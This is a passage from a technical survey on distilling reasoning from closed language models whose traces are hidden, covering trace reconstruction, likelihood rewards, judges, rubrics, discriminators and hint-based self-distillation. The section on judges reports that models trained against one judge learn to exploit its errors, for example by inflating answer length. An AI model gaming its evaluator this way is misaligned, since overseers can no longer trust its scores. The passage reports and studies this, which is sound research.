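After SFT, the student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, calls this stage lightweight and reports that the students with exact traces were still ahead after it. According to OKdiario, the student with exact traces led only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better at smaller amounts. A news agency report, *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* (Asianet Newsable), also describes an advantage at higher inference budgets, meaning that the student could do more computation when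 answering.

One possible explanation is that the student learned to search for longer. A long search helps if the student can finish it, but with a small budget the student may run out before reaching an answer. A student trained on summaries would reach an answer sooner. If this is right, exact traces taught something that the summaries didn't, but the student needed a larger budget per answer to use it.

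OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its traces hidden, and outsiders can't repeat an internal study. The result that the other student did better at smaller budgets is more credible because it weakens the company's case. The comparison also doesn't test rebuilt traces, because the baseline student trained on the visible content as it was.

### Rebuilding traces from outputs

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, argue that hiding a model's reasoning traces doesn't stop others from learning its reasoning. Their method, trace inversion, uses an open model's visible traces to train a reconstruction model to predict each trace from the question, the answer and, in one version, a summary. The reconstruction model then takes a closed model's outputs and writes traces that could have led to them. The learner trains with SFT on each rebuilt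 trace followed by the closed model's answer.

The closed model in the main test was GPT-5.4 mini, and the learners were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The reconstruction model learned from either DeepSeek-R1, which performs about as well as GPT-5.4 mini on the benchmarks used, or a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. JEEBench, the harder test for these learners, has physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. All the rebuilt traces in the table used summaries.

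| Training data | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Its answers and rebuilt traces (reconstruction learned from R1) | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
| Its answers and rebuilt traces (learned from the weak model) | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
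| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| The weak model's own traces and answers | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |

Training on rebuilt traces worked far better than training on answers and summaries, but that comparison overstates the traces' benefit. Training on answers and summaries cut Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 1.6%, so this baseline mainly shows that the format can severely harm a model's performance. Compared with no training, the better set of rebuilt traces raised Qwen's scores by 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 15.4 on JEEBench, and Llama's by 10.3 and 3.3, respectively.

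It is also unclear how much of this improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini. R1's own traces did at least as well as the rebuilt ones in three of the four comparisons, and developers can get R1's traces without using a closed model. The tests with the weak model separate the two sources better. Training on the weak model's own traces lowered Qwen's JEEBench score to 19.7%, while training on traces rebuilt with its help raised the score to 31.6%, so GPT-5.4 mini's outputs must have contributed something. But 31.6% is only 3.3 points more than Qwen scored without training, and Llama gained only 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to be most useful when the closed model is much stronger than any available open model. These tests used outputs for 10,000 questions, and Qwen's scores were still rising at 15,000.

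Treating R1 as if it were closed made it possible to compare rebuilt traces with real ones. With reconstruction learned from the weak model, the rebuilt traces were on average 81% as long as R1's and shared about half their tokens with them. Qwen scored almost the same on MATH-500 with rebuilt traces as with real ones (71.8% versus 72.2%). On JEEBench, it scored 43.7% with real traces, 36.3% with rebuilt ones, and 29.7% with traces rebuilt without summaries. So on JEEBench, the harder test, the summaries carried useful information that the answers lacked, and the real traces carried more.

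When the reconstruction model had learned from R1 itself, models trained on its traces sometimes did slightly better than models trained on R1's own. Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH-500 with the rebuilt traces and 72.2% with the real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rebuilt traces are cleaner examples because they leave out the dead ends. This counts against the idea that a learner needs to see failed attempts, but the difference was 11 problems out of 500, and Qwen still did better on JEEBench with real traces.

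Programming results were worse. Training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs left Qwen at or below its starting score of 28.9% on LiveCodeBench and lowered Llama's score. Even R1's real traces raised Qwen only to 33.2%. Zhang and colleagues blame a reasoning style suited to mathematics and a mismatch with the benchmark's expected answer format.

### Expanding summaries before reinforcement learning

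All of these learners were trained only with SFT. Javaheri and colleagues asked whether rebuilt traces would be good enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They used a simpler reconstruction method, in which a weak model, the expander, received the question and a summary of a correct solution and wrote the solution out in full. The expander had no special training for this task.

They first used an open teacher to compare the expanded summaries with its full traces. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, the learner was the base Llama-3.2-3B, and the expander was the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. In the second round, they repeated both SFT and reinforcement learning on harder questions.

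| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| SFT on full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| SFT on expanded summaries | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, after a second round | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
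| Expanded summaries, after a second round | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

After SFT, models trained on full traces were ahead on every test. Reinforcement learning then nearly closed the gap on Minerva Math and MATH-500, where reinforcement learning after either kind of SFT beat reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues emphasise these two tests because someone copying a stronger model would mostly want help with hard problems.

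On the easier GSM8K, the gap grew to 12 points, and the learner prepared with expanded summaries did worse than one with no preparation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the training questions covered easy problems poorly. The second round closed this gap, but full traces then led by 2.6 and 1.8 points on the harder tests. They note that the two kinds of data may differ in ways that are less apparent after one round.

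Two further runs show that the learner needed the teacher's steps written out as worked reasoning it could imitate. SFT directly on the summaries improved the learner at first, but the benefit disappeared after reinforcement learning. The expander's own solutions, written without summaries, didn't help on the harder tests.

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with three closed models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also had full traces for Claude and GPT-5 mini, and after reinforcement learning, the expanded summaries again gave results similar to those from the full traces. Formatting affected scores about as much as the differences they were trying to measure. Training the learner to start with a separate reasoning section raised its average score from 26.8% to 28.8% with GPT-5 mini's full traces, and from 26.3% to 29.1% with Claude's.

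The experiments covered only mathematics, and the learners had at most 3 billion parameters. Most of the evidence comes from one Llama model. Qwen2.5 models scored the same whether they had trained on full traces, expanded summaries or neither, so their results don't help compare traces with summaries. The problems also required fairly short solutions. The tests allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, whereas R1's traces in Zhang and colleagues' data averaged about 6,100. In the example Javaheri and colleagues print, the open teacher's full trace is a direct solution without false starts, much like the answer a closed model would show. Expanding a summary into such a solution is easier than recovering a long search.

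### Matching the trace to the answer

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, reconstructed reasoning traces without using summaries. To build one reconstruction model that could handle teachers it had never seen, they trained Qwen3-4B on responses from four open model families. For each response, they raised the probability of the trace that had led to it, relative to traces that other models had written for the same question and response. This taught the model which kind of reasoning goes with which kind of answer.

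Shen and colleagues tested resemblance and usefulness separately. For resemblance, they rebuilt one trace from a teacher's own response and another from a different model's response with the same final answer. A judging model chose which was closer to the teacher's real trace. It picked the one rebuilt from the teacher's own response 57–65% of the time, with ties counted as half, and 61% of the time for MiMo, a model family left out of the training. Guessing would give 50%, so the wording of a model's answer gives weak clues to its reasoning.

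To measure usefulness, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with SFT on real or rebuilt traces, keeping the questions and final responses the same.

| Teacher | GSM8K, real traces | GSM8K, rebuilt traces | MATH-500, real traces | MATH-500, rebuilt traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 49.3% | 57.9% | 23.0% | 33.2% |
| Kimi | 56.9% | 53.3% | 27.2% | 27.6% |
| GLM | 48.4% | 52.6% | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| MiMo | 54.0% | 49.6% | 18.6% | 22.6% |

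The learner scored 27.2% and 15.0% on these tests before training. Rebuilt traces also beat real ones on GPQA for all four teachers, for a total of 10 wins in 12 comparisons. The GPQA wins mean little, though, because every learner scored below 20%, and guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

The mathematics results may also reflect the learner more than the traces. Javaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a base model of the same family and size on its own attempts, and it reached 74.5% on GSM8K and 59.0% on MATH-500, well above all the scores in the table. The two groups tested their models differently, and Javaheri and colleagues measured 49.9% on GSM8K before training. Even so, the model could evidently learn to solve many of these problems without a teacher. Much of what the learner gained from SFT may have been the habit of writing clear, complete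 solutions, which a tidy rebuilt trace could teach better than a long real one. Training on a quarter of the rebuilt DeepSeek traces was enough to reach 51.6% on GSM8K.

The learner's score depended heavily on how the traces were reconstructed. Shen and colleagues also rebuilt traces for the same DeepSeek responses using trace inversion without summaries. After training on these traces, the learner scored 28.5% on GSM8K, barely more than before training and less than half its score with their own method. Both methods started from the same questions and responses, so the difference must come from the reconstruction models.

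### Why an unfaithful trace can still teach

A rebuilt trace is faithful if it matches how the teacher reached its answer. Faithfulness may matter little for learning. Suppose a teacher factorises 27 + 3 × 6 as 3 × (9 + 6), and a reconstruction model, given only the answer 45, writes a trace that multiplies first. The reasoning in that trace is correct, even though the teacher reached 45 differently. The learner in the earlier example hardly ever factorised, so the unfaithful trace would also be much closer to its own reasoning.

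A standard inequality makes this more precise. Let q(z|x, o) be the reconstruction model's probability of writing trace z for question x and output o. The learner's probability π(o|x) of reaching the output by any trace then satisfies:

log π(o|x) ≥ E_{z∼q}[ log π(z, o|x) − log q(z|x, o) ]

SFT on rebuilt traces raises the right-hand side because it raises the learner's probability of writing the trace and then the output. The two sides are equal if the rebuilt traces follow π(z|x, o), the distribution of the learner's own traces that lead to this output. The ideal trace for making this output more probable is therefore one the learner might have written itself. The teacher's trace doesn't appear in the formula.

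However, the formula covers only one output. A real trace may contain a method that helps with other questions, such as a rule for when to abandon trial division, which may be missing from a trace that merely fits the answer. So fidelity to the real trace could matter even if it adds nothing on the question at hand.

A rebuilt trace can also be far off-policy for the learner, because another model writes it in its own phrasing after seeing the answer. To factor 8,051, a reconstruction model might propose dividing by 83, find that the result is 97 and stop. Every statement is true, and the answer passes any checker. But a learner that sees only the question might choose 83 once in a thousand attempts. SFT on this trace makes the learner more likely to choose 83 without teaching it how to find that factor.

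Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that training a model on reasoning traces written towards a known answer sharply reduced its accuracy. They had a strong reasoning model write two sets of its own training traces, using the same problems and the same filter for correct answers. For one set, the model saw the correct answer and was asked to reach it, and for the other it saw only the problem. The traces written towards a known answer argued backwards from it and tended to state it early. Varying the prompt showed that the request to justify the answer caused more of the loss in accuracy than seeing the answer did.

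The learner wrote all of this data itself, so a difference between two models can't explain the loss. The text was still off-policy for training, because the learner wrote it in response to a different prompt from the one it would later face. Filtering for correct answers can't catch the problem, because every trace ends in a correct answer.

The other reconstruction methods avoided this damage, although their models were also given the answer. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues trained their reconstruction models on real traces, which start from the question and work forwards. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiment, the summaries already contained the intermediate steps, so the expander was less likely to invent a justification. Their learners also started out weak at mathematics, whereas Lee and colleagues' model already reasoned well, so its performance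 could fall further.

Javaheri and colleagues didn't measure how probable the expanded summaries were for their learner. The expander was the instruction-tuned version of the learner, so its text was probably closer to the learner's own than the Qwen teacher's was. That closeness may have made up for some of the information missing from the summaries. An expander from another model family might have done worse with the same summaries.

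### Whether the results conflict

The results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. OpenAI compared exact traces with summaries and other visible content, while the reconstruction studies compared real traces with rebuilt ones. Javaheri and colleagues came closest to OpenAI's baseline when they trained on summaries without expanding them, and full traces worked better there too. Neither OpenAI's finding nor the mathematics results show whether reconstruction would work on cybersecurity tasks.

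The tasks also differ in how much of the search a user can see. A failed approach to a mathematics problem may appear only in the trace. When a model programs with tools, the user can see its failed commands and their error messages, which is why Javaheri and colleagues expect reconstruction to work on such tasks. But OpenAI's baseline student was still usually behind after SFT, even though it had the tool interactions as well as the summaries. It may have lacked the teacher's reasons for moving from one command to the next, which the commands themselves don't always reveal.

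Model size could change the answer in either direction. The learners in the reconstruction experiments had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Small models may learn more from a short, clean trace than from a long search they can't carry out reliably. A larger learner might make better use of the real trace, but might also need it less if it can already search well. A larger reconstruction model could fill in more of the missing steps, but only those it can work out itself.

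The amount of reinforcement learning also matters, since the learner needs some successes to learn from. If it solves a problem in 4% of attempts after SFT on real traces and in 2% after SFT on rebuilt ones, enough training may make the two versions equally good. If the rates are 1% and 0.001%, the version trained on rebuilt traces would need about 12,500 groups of eight attempts on average to get its first success, so a short run would leave the gap unchanged.

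On this account, after a long run of reinforcement learning, the advantage of real traces would no longer be visible on moderately difficult problems but would still appear on the hardest ones. The small gap that appeared after Javaheri and colleagues' second round, on harder questions, fits this pattern but is weak evidence for it. A better test would measure pass@k on problems that the learner never solves before training, because a benchmark average can stay the same while the learner still cannot solve the hardest problems.

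## Whether an evaluator built from outputs can replace the missing reasoning

A developer can avoid rebuilding the teacher's reasoning by having the learner write its own and using the teacher's output only to score the attempt. All the training text then comes from the learner, so the importance weights are close to 1 and the teacher's missing token probabilities no longer matter. How much the learner gains depends on how much information the score contains about the teacher's skill.

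### Matching a reference answer

The simplest evaluator gives the learner a reward of 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the teacher's and 0 otherwise. If the teacher has factored 8,051 as 83 × 97, the learner earns the reward for any reasoning trace that ends in these factors, whether it found a difference of squares or tried every prime in turn. The teacher's worked solution has no effect on the reward. If the teacher's answer is wrong, the learner earns the reward for giving the same wrong answer.

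Programs often can't tell whether two answers are equivalent. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, point out that whether 1 + 3.14 should count as 1 + π depends on the question and the scoring rule. Their system collects such conventions from its own repeated mistakes, and adopts a new rule only if rechecking old cases produces no new errors. Other outputs have no short answer to compare, and proofs have no final answer at all. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, trained on about 22,000 problems from the mathematics collection Numina, and estimate that their algebra checker couldn't handle at least 40% of them, including some whose answers were whole inequalities.

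### The learner's own probability of the output

A likelihood reward is the probability π(y*|x,z) that the learner assigns to the teacher's output y* given the prompt x and the learner's own trace z. After the learner writes a trace, the developer replaces its answer with the teacher's output and computes this probability in one pass through the model, without comparing the two answers.

This works because of a simple identity. If only y* counts as correct, the average reward of trace z under answer matching is exactly π(y*|x,z), since that is how often the learner would go on to write y*. Suppose a trace for 27 + 3 × 6 leads to 45 nine times in ten. Answer matching gives it 1 or 0 depending on luck, while the likelihood reward is always 0.9. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, prove that the two rewards give the same expected update and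 that the likelihood version is never noisier. The update in their method, VeriFree, is:

E_{z∼π}[ π(y*|x,z) ( ∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y*|x,z) ) ]

The first term in the inner brackets reinforces traces that make the output likely, and the second trains the learner to write the output after those traces. Their sum is π(y*|x) times the direction that makes the output more likely when the learner reasons first. The developer can estimate this sum because the learner wrote all the traces. But π(y*|x) is tiny for a long output, and the update shrinks with it. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens.

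Tang and colleagues use the logarithm of the same probability in their method, JEPO. Its justification is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

log π(y*|x) = log E_{z∼π}[ π(y*|x,z) ] ≥ E_{z∼π}[ log π(y*|x,z) ]

The average reward on the right is a lower bound on the log-probability that the learner reaches the teacher's output by any trace. The bound can be loose. If the learner writes two traces equally often, and the output has probability 0.9 after one and 0.001 after the other, the log-probability is −0.80 but the bound is −3.51. JEPO tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities over several traces before taking the logarithm. In this example, averaging over two traces at a time raises the bound to −2.15, and it approaches −0.80 as the number of traces grows.

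The logarithm suits long outputs because it depends on ratios. A trace that raises a proof's probability from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ raises its natural logarithm by 23, although the probability itself barely changes. However, the single-trace version of JEPO also trains the learner to write the teacher's output with full weight after every trace, good or bad. After a trace that adds first and arrives at 180, the learner would still practise writing 45. Zhou and colleagues argue that this teaches the learner to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree avoids this by giving such traces almost no weight. Tang and colleagues partly confirm the argument. Weighting this training on the teacher's output at 0.01 or less tended to work for short answers, but a weight of about 1 was important for proofs. They suggest that a trace for a proof is often only an outline, so the learner still has to learn to write the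 proof itself.

A third version, *RLPR* (2025), averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. If the learner gives each token of a 100-token output a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003 but the average is 0.9. RLPR also drops prompts whose rewards hardly vary.

These rewards have worked about as well as checkers. VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, while training with a small model that compared answers reached 65.9%. For models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the two methods were within half a point of each other. JEPO did about as well on the MATH test set as reinforcement learning with an algebra checker. On proofs, it gave held-out reference proofs a higher probability than SFT did. Tang and colleagues considered proofs too hard to grade, so this result doesn't show that the learner could write correct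 ones.

A likelihood reward also depends on wording. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases, although RLPR's reward separated right from wrong answers to general questions much better than a rule-based checker or a checking model did. A likelihood reward depends on the solution method too. If the teacher's output is "3 × (9 + 6) = 45", a trace that multiplies first will make this output less likely than a trace that factorises, although both are sound.

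Researchers reported in 2026 that a likelihood reward worked with outputs from the learner's own model family but failed with another model's, so the reward itself may reintroduce the mismatch. If the reward uses the logarithm of the likelihood, subtracting the group's average removes any penalty for unfamiliar wording that is the same for every trace. But traces that imitate the teacher's style may still score higher than traces that reason better. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping only the final answer, if there is one, or by using several correct outputs. Zhou and colleagues found that adding equivalent answers helped slightly on mathematics problems, where answers vary much less in wording than longer outputs do.

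### Judges and rubrics

A judging model can recognise a correct solution that differs from the reference. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked Qwen3-8B whether a learner's Python solution to a word problem was correct, and read the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The reward is:

p(Yes) / ( p(Yes) + p(No) )

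The reward was the judge's score, or 0 if the score was below 0.35. On GSM8K, the judge scored a right solution above a wrong one to the same problem 88% of the time. Adding this reward to ordinary answer checking raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points for learners with 125 and 350 million parameters, and by about 1.5 points for one with 6.7 billion. The judge didn't need known answers, so training could also include many more questions, and some of the gain may come from those.

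A single score can hide what is wrong with an attempt. A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, separates the possible faults. If criterion k has weight w_k, and v_k is 1 when the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

Σ_k w_k v_k / Σ_k w_k

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give a problem that requires showing that n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is never divisible by 2,024. The first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even, so the whole expression is odd and cannot be divisible by 2,024, which is even. One of the learner's attempts factorised correctly but missed the parity argument, and another invented a derivation and guessed 337. A judge giving one overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55. The rubric had five criteria with a total weight of 22. The first attempt met criteria worth 17, for a reward of 0.77. The second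 met only the criterion for stating an answer, worth 5, for a reward of 0.23.

Hong and colleagues build a new rubric for each prompt during training. The teacher sees four of its own responses alongside eight attempts by the learner and writes 4 to 12 criteria that capture the differences. It then checks each attempt against each criterion without its own responses in view. GRPO uses the results as rewards. With a version of GPT-5.2 as the closed teacher and Qwen3-4B as the learner, they compared the rubrics with two other ways of having the teacher score attempts:

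| Reward for Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.2% | 20.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Teacher as a judge | 62.5% | 56.6% | 28.9% | 38.8% |
| Teacher's verbal scores | 61.6% | 55.7% | 29.1% | 37.9% |
| Rubrics | 65.0% | 58.8% | 31.7% | 41.7% |

All four tests are mathematics competitions. The rubrics beat a plain judge by only two to three points, and training with any of the three rewards gave most of the improvement. That improvement may not all have come from the teacher. Qwen3-4B has a separate mode for long reasoning, which was off in these runs, so training may have brought out a skill the model already had. Training on the same problems with answer matching as the reward would help show how much the teacher's judgements added.

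Hong and colleagues also tested an open teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to compare rubrics with on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's token probabilities. The learner's average on the four competitions rose from 15.6% to 45.9% with rubrics, 32.8% with on-policy distillation, and 17.3% with SFT on the teacher's text. In one set of attempts, the rubric score was much higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the teacher's log-probability tended to be lower for right answers. The teacher may assign higher probability to fluent mistakes than to correct solutions in an unfamiliar style. However, on-policy distillation uses the difference between the teacher's and the learner's log-probabilities at each token, not the teacher's alone.

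A rubric can also penalise sound reasoning if its author has seen only one solution, because the rubric may then require steps specific to that solution's method. Hong and colleagues therefore show the teacher several of its own responses, which improved the quality of the rewards more than any other part of the design they tested. However, their method also requires the teacher to respond to the learner's current attempts throughout training, so a fixed set of outputs is not enough.

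Models trained by reinforcement learning against a judge often learn to exploit its errors. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models trained against one rubric judge earned higher and higher scores from it, while a panel of strong judges from other model families did not prefer their responses. In the paper's own runs, training with GPT-4o mini as the judge made the answers of two Qwen-2.5 models much longer, often without a better score than a method that kept answers short. A developer can detect this kind of exploitation with a panel of other judges. Combining the judge with a program that checks final answers can prevent it, but only on tasks that have final answers to check.

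### A discriminator

A developer can also train the evaluator directly on the teacher's outputs. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a discriminator, a model that scores responses, to rate the teacher's response to a prompt above the learner's. With D for its score, y_T for the teacher's response and y for the learner's, its loss is:

−log σ( D(y_T) − D(y) )

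Here σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the teacher's is higher by 2. The learner trains with GRPO to raise its reward, D(y). As the learner improves, the discriminator has to find new differences between the learner's outputs and the teacher's.

Ye and colleagues used 200,000 chat prompts with responses from GPT-5-Chat. GPT-4o graded the results:

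| Model | Before training | SFT on the teacher's responses | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, slightly below the trained 14-billion-parameter model. But the 14-billion-parameter model had trailed by only 1.7 points before training, so the test could hardly show a large difference in ability. Human raters also preferred the discriminator-trained models in almost all comparisons. After SFT, the learner shared more short phrases with the teacher but scored lower, so the discriminator evidently rewarded more than copied wording.

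On mathematics, the discriminator helped much less. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-4B from 24.2% to 27.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 62.5% for a plain judge. They were testing a rival's method, but the gap has a plausible explanation. A discriminator can separate two sets of responses by any reliable difference, such as layout or tone. A learner can remove such differences without getting more answers right, whereas the judge has to decide whether the solution is correct.

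A fixed discriminator is also easy to exploit. When Ye and colleagues stopped updating theirs, the learner began after about 300 steps to produce responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept updating it, training remained stable for thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes also training the discriminator on the learner's older responses, while training the learner only on fresh ones.

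### When every attempt fails

These evaluators can only choose among attempts that the learner makes. Suppose the learner solves a problem with probability 0.001 and makes a group of 16 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁶, or about 98%. With right-or-wrong rewards, the learner learns nothing from such a group, however good the checker is. On average, only about one group in 63 contains a success. The teacher's trace might have contained the step that the learner lacks, but a score of zero doesn't show what that step is.

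Graded rewards can still rank failed attempts. In the parity example, both attempts missed the main argument, but the rubric gave a higher score to the one with the correct factorisation. Likelihood rewards also vary between failed attempts. Tang and colleagues used this variation in a combined method that applies JEPO when no attempt in a group passes the algebra checker and ordinary reinforcement learning otherwise. On the Numina problems, the combination kept the advantages of both. But partial credit helps only if it leads towards a solution, and a learner could become very good at factorising without ever using parity.

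SFT before reinforcement learning deals with the cause more directly because it can raise the success rate. The discriminator also worked best after SFT on the teacher's responses. When Ye and colleagues skipped this step for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score on the chat test fell from 50.8 to 49.7. But if the teacher's reasoning is hidden, SFT on outputs alone can teach the learner to skip its own reasoning.

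The developer can also get successes by putting the teacher's output in the learner's prompt as a hint during training and letting the learner write the reasoning. If the hint raises the success rate to 0.1, only about 19% of groups contain no success. The learner then has to succeed without the hint.

### The teacher's actions as a hint

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents two such methods for tool-use tasks in which a closed teacher model's actions are visible but its reasoning is not. The teacher's actions are privileged information, which the learner has during training but not when it is deployed.

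In the first method, π-Distill, the learner attempts each task with the hint, and one set of parameters learns to act both with and without it. Write s for the task so far, I for the hint, o for everything the learner writes and R(o) for its reward. Training maximises α times the first expression below plus 1 − α times the second:

with the hint: E_{o∼π(·|s,I)}[ R(o) ] − β KL( π(·|s,I) ‖ π(·|s) )

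without it: E_{o∼π(·|s,I)}[ R(o) π(o|s)/π(o|s,I) ] − β KL( π(·|s,I) ‖ π(·|s) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets its weight. The first expression trains the learner to use the hint while staying close to what it would write without one. The second trains the learner without the hint on attempts made with it. These attempts are off-policy, but both probabilities in the importance weight π(o|s)/π(o|s,I) come from the same model, so the developer can compute both, which would be impossible for text from a closed teacher.

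With exact weights, though, the reward term in the second expression has the same average as in ordinary reinforcement learning without a hint, so whatever the hint adds must come from elsewhere. The hint can reduce noise by making successes more frequent in the sample. The divergence term makes the learner imitate its hinted attempts, and the shared parameters can carry over what it learns in the first expression. GRPO's token-by-token ratios also correct less than the full weight would.

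The second method is on-policy self-distillation. The learner attempts the task without the hint, and training maximises:

E_{o∼π(·|s)}[ R(o) ] − β KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s,I) )

The penalty compares each token with what the same model would have written if it had seen the hint. This is on-policy distillation with the hinted model as the teacher.

Penaloza and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher because its visible reasoning let them compare their methods with training on full traces. τ-Bench retail simulates customer service for a shop, and in TravelPlanner the model plans trips with tools. The ranges for π-Distill cover α = 0, 0.5 and 1.

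| Training | TravelPlanner, Qwen3-4B | TravelPlanner, Qwen3-8B | τ-Bench retail, Qwen3-4B | τ-Bench retail, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 23.6% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 27.5% | 15.2% | 23.9% |
| SFT on actions, then reinforcement learning | 23.3% | 31.3% | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| SFT on full traces, then reinforcement learning | 26.4% | 32.3% | 23.3% | 29.1% |
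| On-policy self-distillation | 29.8% | 37.5% | 23.1% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill | 28.2–33.8% | 40.7–44.1% | 22.5–25.3% | 29.7–31.1% |

Using only actions, π-Distill beat SFT on full traces followed by reinforcement learning in most comparisons. Its clearest lead was on TravelPlanner with the larger model, where its worst version was 8.4 points ahead. On τ-Bench, the differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The larger model nearly matched DeepSeek-V3.1's 45.0% on TravelPlanner, but not its 51.3% on τ-Bench.

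The result doesn't show that the hidden reasoning is worthless, because the two approaches differ in how they train the learner as well as in what they show it. SFT makes the learner copy DeepSeek's reasoning word for word, while π-Distill lets it write its own. Running π-Distill with and without DeepSeek's reasoning in the hint could measure the reasoning's value, but none of the three kinds of hint in the study included it. Both methods also had a reward for completing the task, which a developer with only a closed model's outputs might not have.

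Other results suggest that weaker models still need the reasoning. On seven question-answering tests that used a search tool and were not part of the training, the 4-billion-parameter model did best with SFT on full traces followed by reinforcement learning, while the 8-billion-parameter model did better with two versions of π-Distill and with self-distillation. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B couldn't complete the main tasks even with a hint, so Penaloza and colleagues first had to train it on full traces.

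A more informative hint isn't always better. The experiments compared three hints: the teacher's tool calls with their arguments, the tool calls alone, and a summary written by the learner. With π-Distill, performance generally fell as the hint moved the learner further from what it would write without one, which is a smaller version of the mismatch problem. Some hints changed the learner's output so little that it stopped using them when training used only the first expression. Combining both expressions equally was the most reliable choice. Self-distillation usually benefited from the most detailed hint, except when the hint caused a very large divergence.

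### Scoring each step

An attempt's score doesn't show which of its steps were good, so answer matching penalises sound steps along with the mistake that made the answer wrong. A rubric identifies faults more precisely, but GRPO still adds up the scores for its criteria and applies one number to every token. Comparing several attempts can offset this, but the signal for each step is weak in long traces because they contain so many steps.

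Self-distillation can score each token separately. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show the model feedback f on an attempt it has just made and recompute the probability of every token in the attempt. The advantage of token y_t is:

A_t = log π(y_t|x, f, y_<t) − log π(y_t|x, y_<t)

In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, but no corrected program, the model's predictions differed from its earlier answer at only a few tokens, where the function included n.

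On competitive programming problems, where the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, this method reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. Science questions and tool use provided no such messages, so the learner's own successful attempts served as feedback on its failures. On those tasks, the method averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. Error messages can also help when every attempt fails, because they differ even if the rewards are all zero. On programming questions that the model solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts, the method found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

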